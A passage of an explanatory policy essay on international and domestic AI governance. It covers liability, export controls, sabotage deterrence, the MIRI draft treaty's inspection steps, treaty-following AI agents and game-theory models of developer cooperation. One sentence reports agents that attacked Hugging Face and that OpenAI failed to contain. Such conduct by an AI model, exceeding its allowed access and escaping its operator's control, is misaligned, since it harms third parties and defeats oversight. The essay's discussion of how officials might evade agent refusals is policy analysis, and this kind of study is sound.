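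New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the Californian law and uses the same compute threshold. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Amodei groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315, from early 2026, as transparency legislation. These laws mainly give the public, the press and the courts more information. They also give the FTC more definite promises to enforce than the Accord does.

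The US government can also act without an AI law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models on national security grounds, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. The episode shows that a government can move as fast as a company when it wants to. But the paper cites legal scholars who consider such improvised regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation under a statute. Developers also learn little from it about how to avoid another suspension. Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer a new expert agency with powers set by Congress.

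Sacks would rely mainly on product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. In September, he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and told them to stop asking for an approval process that would supersede liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability claims will become easier in the EU from 9 December 2026, when new rules will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability. An injured person will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was negligent.

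Amodei wants liability as well as regulation, and would not let a company escape a lawsuit by showing that it had complied with the new law. Liability gives developers a reason to prevent harms that courts can trace to them and value in money. It does less to prevent a catastrophe whose damages would exceed the developer's assets, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Courts also usually act after the damage is done, whereas an agency with the power to block training could act before it.

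### Regulatory capture

Sacks's main objection to an approval process is regulatory capture. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of pursuing it through a strategy "based on fear-mongering". According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he returned to the theme in August 2026, after Demis Hassabis proposed a body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Sacks called the proposed body a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China moved ahead.

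Amodei replies that the rules he supports fall entirely or mostly on frontier companies. Whether that is true depends on how the law defines a frontier company. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress leaked in October, and Sacks complained that it treated any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that today's leading models use about 10^27, so the bill's threshold was about 100 times lower. Sacks accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but thought it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

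He has a good point about that threshold. A safety team and an outside audit take a much larger share of a small company's budget than of Anthropic's, and a fixed threshold covers more companies each year. Legislators can fix this fairly easily. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, and California adds a revenue test, which spares a small company even if its model is large. An agency could also raise the threshold as frontier models advance, but it would have to check that the newly exempt models had not become dangerous.

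Safety advocates had nearly the opposite complaint about the same draft, that it was too weak. It would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and thought it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, admired the November essay but said that Anthropic should be judged by its actions. He said that this was the only federal bill the company had promoted, and that the bill would also have overridden some state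 laws.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to the criticism by promising to revise the draft. The November essay differs from the draft on both of Bullock's points, since Amodei now wants the government to be able to block training and states to be free to pass stricter laws. Bullock doubts that the company will lobby for what the essay describes, and he suggests writing such a bill to see whether Anthropic supports it.

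The episode supports the general fear of regulatory capture, since a developer drafted the law that was to govern it. But it doesn't show that voluntary rules are safer from that influence, because companies write those rules themselves and no legislator has to vote for them.

The evaluators could also be captured. Few people outside the industry can assess a frontier model, and Sacks has questioned METR's independence. Under Amodei's plan, the government would supply or license the evaluators, so a company could not simply hire the most lenient one. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries that the regulator would hold a kill switch over the industry with nobody checking how it was used. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process and safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would probably also need a right to appeal to a court, which would slow down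 the decision to block a model.

### Reaching developers abroad

If one careless company is enough to endanger the public, it matters little which country that company is in. Amodei's argument against relying on voluntary promises therefore also counts against relying on one country's law, unless that country can influence developers elsewhere.

The simplest way for a state to reach foreign developers is through their customers. The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and a foreign provider must normally appoint a representative in the EU. This approach works best on developers that need European revenue and keep their models on their own servers, where they can switch off access. It works less well on open-weight models. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data,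 and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download the model and run it themselves. Banning such models also hurts domestic users. Hot Air reports that many American companies have come to depend on Chinese open-weight models, which cost as little as a thirtieth as much to run.

A developer can also give up a state's market. Meta withheld some of its models from Europe in 2024, blaming the regulatory environment, but kept developing them. If the danger comes from training or internal use, a state that controls only sales has little power over a developer willing to sell elsewhere instead.

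Controls on chips let a state act earlier, while a model is being trained. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The rules also cover many chips made in other countries with American technology. Amodei would block shipments of both the chips and the machines, and also stop Chinese developers from using data centres abroad by remote access. Export rules were written for goods that cross borders, so a Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia and train its model on restricted chips without importing any. To prevent this, cloud companies would have to find out who their customers are and what they are running.

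Amodei also wants tighter security for model weights and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. Otherwise, a Chinese company could get some of the benefits of American chips without owning any. According to thezvi, he supports three chip bills, known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

Export controls make it easier to enforce rules at home, because they let American developers slow down with less risk of losing their lead over China. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day waiting period delayed each new American model by the full 90 days, and Chinese developers did not slow down, the lead would be gone after two to four models. This calculation is pessimistic, because developers can do other work during the wait and Chinese developers learn partly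 from American models, but it shows why Amodei wants both export controls and domestic rules.

The present controls, though, give Chinese developers no incentive to follow safety rules, because a developer that tests its models carefully is denied the same chips as one that does not. Amodei would keep the controls even while the United States sought China's cooperation on safety. The US government has also used chips for other ends. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the rules had allowed, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Foreign developers are unlikely to see a sale on those terms as a reward for safe conduct.

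Refusing to sell a state chips may lead it to learn to make its own, and guarantees its chipmakers a home market. Supporters of controls answer that this takes years, especially without the best chipmaking machines, and that even a temporary delay is worth having. The evidence on how well the delay is working is mixed. Hot Air reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index of model quality. A single index may overstate a model's quality, and good results do not show how many chips China has to run such models for millions of users. But if the gap is that small, control over chips is not giving American developers much time to be careful.

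Coercion can also make a rival less willing to cooperate. After Amodei's September essay, which called for both a slowdown and restrictions on China, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned that spreading fear and seeking confrontation would harm international efforts to govern AI. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook". China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, which chipmakers need, then suspended most of them in a truce with Washington. Defenders of export controls reply that the rivalry predates the controls, and that China will take American proposals more seriously if it cannot win by ignoring them. That is possible, but pressure produces cooperation only if the other side can end it by cooperating, and Washington has not told China of any safety standard it could meet to get the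 chips.

### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) suggest that an international organisation should certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether each government has adopted agreed standards for civilian AI and enforces them on developers in its territory. Member countries would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips. A country might have to apply both restrictions to keep its own certificate.

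This last condition matters most, because it stops members from quietly trading with holdouts. It also puts more pressure on outsiders to join as membership grows. A country may not mind staying out when certified states buy a tenth of its exports, but it probably will when they buy two-thirds. The ozone treaty used trade restrictions in a similar way.

The scheme lies between national enforcement and a treaty. States would have to agree on standards and set up the certifying body, but that body would inspect governments, which is less intrusive than inspecting private laboratories. Each government would keep the power to license, fine and prosecute its own developers. A country that distrusted foreign inspectors could therefore still join. A country that stayed out would know what it had to do to regain access to trade.

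The proposed certification scheme would be much harder to start than to maintain. If the United States or China stayed out, certified countries would have to cut off one of their largest trading partners, and many would refuse. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods depended on AI, since most goods may soon do so. Members could begin with those that are easiest to identify, such as chips, cloud services and access to models. The proposal also leaves out military AI, so a government could move a dangerous project into its defence ministry and keep its certificate.

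### Deterrence by sabotage

The most coercive proposal requires neither trade nor agreement on standards. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. They argue that if one state tried to gain decisive power over the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the situation between the great powers.

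A rival would first spy on the project to learn what it was doing. It might then sabotage training covertly, for example through an insider who corrupts the data, and move on to overt cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. Its last resort would be to bomb the data centres. Because each state knows the others can do this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so none should start one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

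The threat of attack could enforce only a very crude rule. A state might bomb a data centre to stop a rival from dominating the world, but it would be very unlikely to do so because a company there had skipped a test for biological risks. For lesser dangers, such as terrorists obtaining a capable model, Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on other measures, including tight control of chips and model weights.

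The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails on timing. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, when there is usually little doubt that one has happened. A state that wants to stop an AI project has to act before the project succeeds, relying on what its spies believe. As an invented example, suppose that in any year there is a 5% chance that a rival is running a forbidden project. The spies detect a real project 80% of the time and raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. In a hundred such years they would raise about four true alarms and nine or ten false ones, so about 70% of alarms would be mistaken. If they cut the false alarm rate to 1%, about 80% of alarms would be real. Deterrence therefore needs very good intelligence if forbidden projects are rare.

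The target can make mistakes too. Large training runs often fail because of faulty hardware or software, and a government that expects sabotage may blame a rival for an ordinary breakdown. Even if it correctly suspects sabotage, it may blame and retaliate against the wrong country, since a competent attacker would hide its identity.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang respond by proposing that states start with mild steps and inspect each other's projects, possibly with AI tools that reveal little beyond what the inspectors need to know. Mild steps make errors less dangerous, because mistakenly slowing a harmless training run does much less damage than mistakenly bombing a data centre. But a government determined to win may put up with mild sabotage, repair the damage and move its project somewhere harder to reach. Inspections would reduce errors without weakening the threat of enforcement, but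 rivals would first have to agree to admit each other's inspectors.

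## The case for a treaty and an international inspecting body

Before rivals can inspect each other's AI projects, they have to agree on who may enter, who can order an inspection, and what happens if inspectors find a violation. Supporters of a treaty think neither companies nor individual governments can settle these terms alone. An American regulator has no right to enter a Chinese laboratory, and the Chinese government would not take that regulator's word that American developers had stopped. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said even developers who worry about the technology are afraid to slow down because rival companies or countries might go ahead, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*.

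A promise that nobody can check does little to calm that fear. In an invented example, two states would both prefer a joint halt to a race. Each scores 10 if both halt, 0 if it races while the other halts, −20 if both race, and −60 if it halts while the other secretly races. Without inspections, a state should halt only if it thinks the chance that the other will secretly race is below 20%. If inspectors would catch nine in ten secret projects early enough for it to start racing too, it can halt even if it puts that chance at 70% and cheating carries no penalty.

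In an open letter on 14 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called voluntary self-regulation insufficient and asked for independent verification of what AI systems can do, according to El Espectador's *ONU da alerta roja por uso de IA*.

### A ban led by the United States and China

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, have written a full treaty text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries had to stop, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The paper therefore proposes a worldwide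 halt, led by those two countries and possibly lasting decades.

Under the draft treaty, members would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, about a thousandth of what today's leading models take. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and smaller ones would not. People could keep using existing models. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility open to inspectors. Better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year, so the draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train.

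Two bodies would run the agreement. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy and approve inspections of suspected sites. It could act only if all its members agreed. A technical body would keep the chip registers, coordinate the inspectors and propose changes to the detailed rules. Either council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

### From suspicion to penalty

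Suppose a member state with no seat on the council hides 2,000 H100s in a warehouse and starts training a model on them. American intelligence notices how much power the building uses, or an employee reports it. (Members would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.) The case would then go through these steps:

1. The state had 120 days after the agreement took effect to register its chip clusters, with their locations and serial numbers where available, and it must update the register every 90 days. The warehouse is missing from it.
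2. The United States notifies the state, the council and the head of the technical body. The state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. Nobody votes.
3. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the United States can request a challenge inspection, meaning an inspection of a suspected site at short notice. The United States and China must both vote for it. The suspected state then has 24 hours to open the site, and foreign officials may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. Both the state that asked for the inspection and the state under suspicion must accept the inspectors.
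4. The inspectors report to the council, which decides whether the state has broken the agreement. Both members must agree again. They do not have to prove what the state intended, because the draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.
5. The council can order more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware.

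Even if the council voted at once, inspectors might not enter until six days after the complaint. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, 2,000 H100s could complete 10^24 operations in just under six days, so the state could reach the limit before inspectors entered. Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose, so reaching it matters less than it might seem. The same chips would need about 16 years to match the training of a leading model today. Doing so in six months would take about 64,000 chips, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find clusters of around 10,000.

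The voting rule is a bigger problem. The MIRI draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, an inspection goes ahead only if every council member votes for it. China could therefore block the inspection, the finding and the penalty for a warehouse in China, and the United States could do the same for one in Nevada.

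The United States and China would still each have some power over the other. Inspectors would be in the declared data centres all the time, with no vote needed to send them. Any training run that requires approval would need it in writing from both an American and a Chinese inspector, so either country could stop the other's declared training. But neither could force an inspection of an undeclared building.

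The draft's remaining means of enforcement is force. Any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could take protective action without a vote. It should try sanctions and similar measures first, except in an emergency, and it must publish its reasons and say when it would stop. The council would review the action afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself. The draft therefore relies on much the same threat of sabotage against its two strongest members as the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, though with better information about what the other side is doing.

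Scher and colleagues justify protective action as self-defence under the UN Charter, and they think such action may require striking before superintelligence exists. Many lawyers would resist this. A panel at a London conference in October 2026 debated the risks of stretching self-defence to cover perceived future threats, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *London Conference On International Law 2026* (2026). A training run is not an armed attack, and a government that wanted to bomb a rival's data centre for other reasons could claim it housed a superintelligence project.

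Non-members normally could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They could still rent computing power in member states, where inspectors would monitor its use. Like members, they could face protective action. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. These terms give states a strong reason to join but also a reason to hesitate, since leaving would mean giving up large-scale AI.

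The treaty binds states, so the companies that train models are not parties to it. Each government would have to pass its own law, punish its own developers for violations, and halt and report any illegal training run it discovered. An international inspectorate would therefore still need national regulators.

### Other designs

Many proposals use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, expressed support in 2023 for an AI organisation like the IAEA (Miotti and Wasil, 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*). A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues that nuclear technology showed the limits of national regulation and that AI now needs its own institution too. According to the post, China was the first major power to formally propose one, in July 2025.

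Governments declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and a board of 35 states decides, usually by majority, whether each has complied and whether to refer a breach to the Security Council. Scher and colleagues liken their council to this board, but their council requires two states to agree, while the board can outvote any of its members. The nuclear system also requires full inspection only of states without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers decide which of their own sites to open. An AI treaty could not exempt the strongest states in this way, because they have most of the chips and developers.

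Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty that would let development continue under supervision. A developer that used more than a set amount of training compute would have to pass audits of its models, information security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Their list of existing institutes includes none in China, so the network would have to admit a Chinese body before it could supervise both leading countries.

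The two plans differ mainly over testing. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit models by what they can do, but believe that nobody can predict this before training, so they count operations instead. The conditional treaty depends on auditors' judgement, and Scholefield and colleagues accept that present tests cannot certify a model as safe. They cite the researcher Righetti, who observes that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous, since answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon. A deadlock between the institutes over such a model would stop the project if developers had to prove that their models are safe, as Miotti and Wasil propose, but would let it continue if the institutes had to prove danger.

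Proposals also differ on which models to cover. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil would start regulating at 10^21 operations, while the campaign group PauseAI would start at 10^25, 10,000 times higher.

*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) would make large companies members of an international body alongside states, because they control much of the technology and often agree on standards faster than governments do. Bayer argues that such a body can compel cooperation only if it controls something its members need. For example, ICANN, which manages internet domain names, can make a website's address stop working. Bayer doubts that computing power, data or algorithms are narrow enough to serve this purpose. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about chips, because few companies can make the most advanced ones.

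| Proposal | Who decides, and any veto | Pressure on non-members |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | The United States and China; each has a veto | No AI chips; sanctions, and attack as a last resort |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | A network of AI safety institutes, which can pause development | None set out in its summary |
| Bayer's Global AI Treaty Organisation | States and large companies; governments can veto basic standards | Depends on controlling something they need |
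| Certification of countries (Trager and colleagues) | An international body judges governments; member states apply the penalties | No imports of goods made using AI; possibly no chips |
| The IAEA, for comparison | A board of 35 states, usually by majority; five states can veto UN sanctions | Many suppliers refuse to sell them nuclear technology |

### What international law already covers

Lawyers can do some of the work before governments agree on a treaty. Four days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the company leaders' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Koh and other experts had formed the Oxford Process, which issued statements on how international law applies to cyber operations, each signed by more than 100 leaders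 in the field. He said they did this because official efforts to develop such norms had stalled, and the group planned to take up AI as well, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*.

Such statements rest on the idea that general rules apply to new technology without being rewritten. A separate essay in Just Security points out that the International Court of Justice applied the ban on the use of force to all weapons, whatever their technology. By the same reasoning, a state that used AI agents to wreck another state's power grid could be breaking existing law.

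This would help a victim make its case after an attack. It does not limit the size of the models anyone may train or give inspectors the right to enter a data centre, so it could support a treaty but not replace one. The Council of Europe's convention, the first binding treaty on AI, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. El Espectador reported in September 2026 that the convention still lacked the ratifications needed to take effect.

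### Treaty-following AI

Governments dislike having foreigners watch what they do. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the legal research institute LawAI, suggests a way to reduce the need for such monitoring. States would build their AI agents to generally follow instructions but refuse any that would breach a designated treaty, which the paper calls an "AI-guiding treaty".

If an official asked such an agent to buy chips through shell companies for an unregistered data centre, the agent would compare the request with the treaty and refuse. A government that relied on agents for most of its purchasing, planning and military logistics would find a large violation hard to organise. The paper expresses the hope that other states could then trust that government with less intrusive monitoring, and that agents would not hunt for loopholes on its behalf.

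For this to work, an agent would have to refuse reliably, even when officials disguised a task, split it among several agents or tried to retrain the model. Developers can't yet promise anything close to that reliability. OpenAI failed to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, even though it had strong reasons to do so.

The agent would also have to understand the treaty. A rule such as "No training run above 10^24 operations" is fairly easy to apply, but lawyers argue for years about what counts as "necessary and proportionate". The paper considers having agents follow the usual rules of treaty interpretation, or writing special rules into each treaty and creating a tribunal to settle disputes. Neither approach would help if an agent had been falsely told that the data centre was registered.

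The hardest condition to meet is that other states can check which agents a government uses. A government could show inspectors a law-abiding agent while keeping an obedient one in its defence ministry, or ask human staff to do what the agent refused. To rule this out, inspectors would need access to some of the government's most secret systems, which would bring back much of the intrusion the idea was meant to avoid.

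The paper also favours treating an agent's acts as those of the state that deployed it, so that a government could not blame its software for a breach. It does not yet cover agents that private companies use. Treaty-following AI might therefore make governments more trustworthy treaty partners, but it would not directly restrain the developers that most shared rules address.

### Who would control the body

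The most serious objection to a strong inspectorate is that someone could capture or abuse it, and the MIRI draft gives good grounds for this fear. Two governments would control the council, choose the head of the technical body and pay its regular budget. Those two could agree to amend the treaty for everyone, while other members could only make recommendations. The technical body could require devices that let the council switch off chips remotely. Governments would also monitor the employment of people who had worked on restricted research, a power that an authoritarian state could easily turn against its critics.

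Some proposals would concentrate power further. In another paper, Miotti and Wasil propose that a single multinational institution develop all models above 10^24 operations. Whoever controlled that institution would control the most capable AI in the world, and no competitor could check its power.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some risk of authoritarianism but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever made, with little public oversight. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. They also argue that narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries would limit abuse.

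This answer persuades only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone who doubts that would have to accept a powerful new institution now to prevent something that may never happen.

The vetoes in the draft protect the United States and China from each other but leave India and Brazil exposed if the two act together. The council could admit more members, but each new veto would make inspections harder to approve. Majority voting would avoid that problem, but a great power might refuse to join if it could be outvoted on inspecting its own military sites. If the vetoes stay, it will also be hard to enforce the rules against the United States or China.

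### Secrets and weak rules

Inspectors could leak what they see. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre might learn how a company trains its models, and an American inspector in China might learn what the army runs on its chips. To reduce this risk, the MIRI draft would have officials supervise and log access to training data, bar inspectors from taking storage devices away, and allow more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. Technical methods might also let inspectors check compliance with a rule without seeing much else.

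Another clause weakens these protections by requiring the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Any other member would therefore be telling both powers where its chips are and what it trains on them. Scher and colleagues include the clause because they believe neither country would trust an agreement it could not check for itself. They acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead. A halt would at least make stolen training methods less valuable, because nobody could legally use them to train a larger model.

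The remaining objection is that states will join only if the rules require little of them. Climate treaties are a discouraging example. The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets, and the United States refused to ratify it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 ended the deadlock by letting each country set its own commitments and revise them over time, as Infobae's *De Estocolmo a Ginebra* (2026) recounts. An AI treaty on the Paris model might resemble the Seoul commitments, except that governments rather than companies would choose their own thresholds.

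Supporters of a treaty propose different ways to make one feasible. Bayer would limit it to catastrophes that every state wants to avoid, leaving out human rights, jobs and other subjects on which governments disagree. Governments would find that purpose easier to agree on, but they could still refuse to admit inspectors. Scholefield and colleagues would start with measures that are ready now and adapt the rest as research improves. Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China start with hotlines and information sharing and work up to binding limits, then use access to chips and, if necessary, sanctions to bring in other countries.

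That last plan could put real pressure on countries that cannot make their own chips. It would do much less to bring in China or the United States, which have chip industries. Those two would accept strict rules only if they feared superintelligence more than they feared each other. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this did not exist in 2025. Lee Jae-min, a law professor in Seoul, thinks a global agreement could take years and that emergency channels may be the most governments can agree on for now (Lee, in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*).

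## Whether cooperation weakens as the number of developers grows

If a treaty takes years to negotiate, developers will have to rely on each other's restraint in the meantime, while new competitors keep arriving. Most people would expect a promise among three companies to hold better than one among thirty. Economists have studied similar questions for decades, mainly about cartels, traders and environmental treaties, and much of their work supports that expectation. But the effect of group size depends on how much a developer gains by cheating, how soon the others find out, and who punishes the cheater, and under some assumptions the effect disappears.

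### When the end of cooperation is the only penalty

Suppose n developers share a market worth V in each period. If they all follow a safety rule, each earns V/n. A developer that breaks the rule gets ahead of the others and earns all of V for that period. The others find out with probability q. If they do, they abandon the rule too, and the resulting race leaves everyone with nothing from then on. If they don't, they keep following the rule in the next period.

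Developers also value later income less than present income, treating a sum that arrives one period from now as worth a fraction d of the same sum today. This fraction, the discount factor, is close to 1 for a patient developer and close to 0 for one that thinks only of the present.

A developer that always complies expects V/n now, dV/n in the next period, d²V/n in the one after, and so on, which adds up to V/(n(1 − d)). A developer that cheats once gets V now, and with probability 1 − q it goes on to earn the same income as before from the next period. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating if

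V/(n(1 − d)) ≥ V + d(1 − q)V/(n(1 − d))

which simplifies to

q ≥ (n − 1)(1 − d)/d.

A developer that plans to cheat in every period until the others notice faces exactly the same condition.

With d = 0.9, two developers can sustain the rule if they have an 11% chance of detecting a violation, but six need a 56% chance and ten need certainty. For twenty, the formula gives an impossible probability of 2.1, so they could not sustain the rule even if they detected every violation. As the group grows, each honest developer's share of the market shrinks, so it gains more by cheating to take the whole market and loses less if it is caught.

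Faster detection allows a much larger group to keep the rule. If the others are certain to notice cheating, the largest group that can keep the rule is 1/(1 − d), which is ten developers when the discount factor d is 0.9. This assumes that a developer that cheats keeps its gains for a whole period. If a period is a year but the others notice within a month, the monthly discount factor of about 0.991 applies instead, and the limit rises to about 114 developers.

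### When someone outside imposes the penalty

Now suppose a developer has one opportunity to cheat, and its rivals will not respond. An outside authority catches it with probability q and imposes a penalty F. The developer earns V/n if it complies and expects V − qF if it cheats, so it complies if

qF ≥ V(1 − 1/n).

| Developers | Chance of detection needed if the only penalty is the end of cooperation (d = 0.9) | Expected outside penalty needed (qF) |
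|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 0.50V |
| 6 | 56% | 0.83V |
| 10 | 100% | 0.90V |
| 20 | Impossible | 0.95V |

The outside penalty needed to deter cheating also rises with the number of developers, but an expected penalty of V is enough for any number. An authority that catches half of all cheats could deter them with a penalty of 2V, whether it supervised five developers or five hundred. This is a good reason to rely less on reciprocity and more on a state or an inspectorate as an industry grows.

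This assumes that q, the chance of catching a cheat, stays the same as the group grows. An authority with enough staff to audit two developers in each period would catch every cheat in a group of two, a third of cheats in a group of six and a tenth in a group of twenty. The penalty it needed would rise from 0.5V to 2.5V and then to 9.5V, more than most developers could pay. Outside enforcement therefore remains effective as the group grows only if the authority can hire more inspectors. When developers monitor each other, q might fall because each has more competitors to watch, or rise because more people are watching and more employees move between companies and talk about their previous employers.

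### How much a cheat gains

The condition for reciprocity is so strict mainly because, in the model, a developer that cheats takes the whole market. A real developer that skipped a month of tests would win some customers, but its limited supply of chips and sales staff would keep it from serving the whole market. Suppose instead that each developer earns 1 in a period when it complies, 3 when it cheats, and nothing after cooperation ends. With d = 0.9, a 22% chance of detection is then enough to deter cheating, whether there are two developers or two hundred.

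This is an example of a general result about repeated games, in which the same players meet again and again (surveyed in Wolitzky, 2022, *Cooperation in Large Societies*). If everyone sees what everyone else does, the patience needed for cooperation does not depend on the number of players, as long as there is a limit to what a player can gain by cheating and cooperation stays clearly better than its collapse. Large groups then have trouble cooperating only if growth changes one of these conditions, or if players can no longer see what the others are doing.

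Market share may also matter more than the number of developers. If cheating can win a developer the whole market, one that already has 40% of it will comply when the chance of detection is at least 17%, again with d = 0.9. One with 5% will never comply, whether it has two rivals or nineteen. This calculation exaggerates the danger, because a small company probably could not take over the whole market. But it suggests that adding a small, desperate developer to a group weakens reciprocity more than adding another large one with a business to protect.

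### What members of a large group know about each other

Economists often blame poor information for the failure of cooperation in large groups. Dixit (2003), in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, imagines traders spread around a circle. They meet neighbours more often than they meet distant traders and are more likely to hear when a neighbour has cheated someone, but honest trade with distant partners is worth more. Without outside enforcement, traders are honest only with partners who are close enough, and everyone is honest only if the circle is small. Once the circle grows beyond that size, the extent of honest trade is likely to shrink. Paying for outside enforcement then becomes worthwhile, although the traders may be no better off than a small community that governs itself.

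Distance in this model can be social or economic as well as geographic. American developers hire from each other and talk to the same journalists, so news of a broken promise travels fast among them. It probably travels more slowly between American and Chinese developers. Adding a Chinese developer to an agreement among American developers could therefore weaken it more than adding another American one.

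Kandori (1992) is more optimistic in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*. He studied people who keep changing partners, so a victim may never meet the cheat again. He found that a community can sustain cooperation if other members punish someone who has cheated one of them, even when each person knows only their own experience. Wolitzky explains that everyone starts out cooperating but stops for good after meeting one person who defects. The victim of a single defection then defects against others, who do the same in turn, until defection reaches the person who started it. Because defection spreads exponentially, even a fairly large community can punish a cheat soon enough to deter cheating.

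Wolitzky reports that if each player has even a small fixed chance of being someone who always defects, cooperation among strangers fails once the group is large enough, however patient the other players are. Being able to recognise partners helps only if each pair meets often or if players can tell each other what they know about everyone else. Such gossip can sustain cooperation in these models because the amount of information it carries grows with the size of the group.

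These results apply only loosely to AI developers, because developers know one another and a dangerous release affects all of them at once rather than a single partner. But a developer that never joins the agreement does resemble the player who always defects. If some members respond to this holdout by relaxing their own compliance, and others respond to them in the same way, one company outside the agreement can undo it. Members could prevent this by treating the holdout separately and judging each other only on their own conduct, but they would need separate information about each developer.

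Wolitzky quantifies the information that cooperation needs by measuring monitoring in bits, or yes-or-no answers. If monitoring is imperfect and supplies K bits per period about N players, incentives to cooperate almost vanish when (1 − d)N/K is very large. A single figure for the whole group, such as the level of pollution in a shared river, becomes less useful as members join, a problem that separate reports on each member avoid. By the same reasoning, an annual count of AI incidents across the industry would do little to discipline twenty developers, but auditing each one separately might do a lot.

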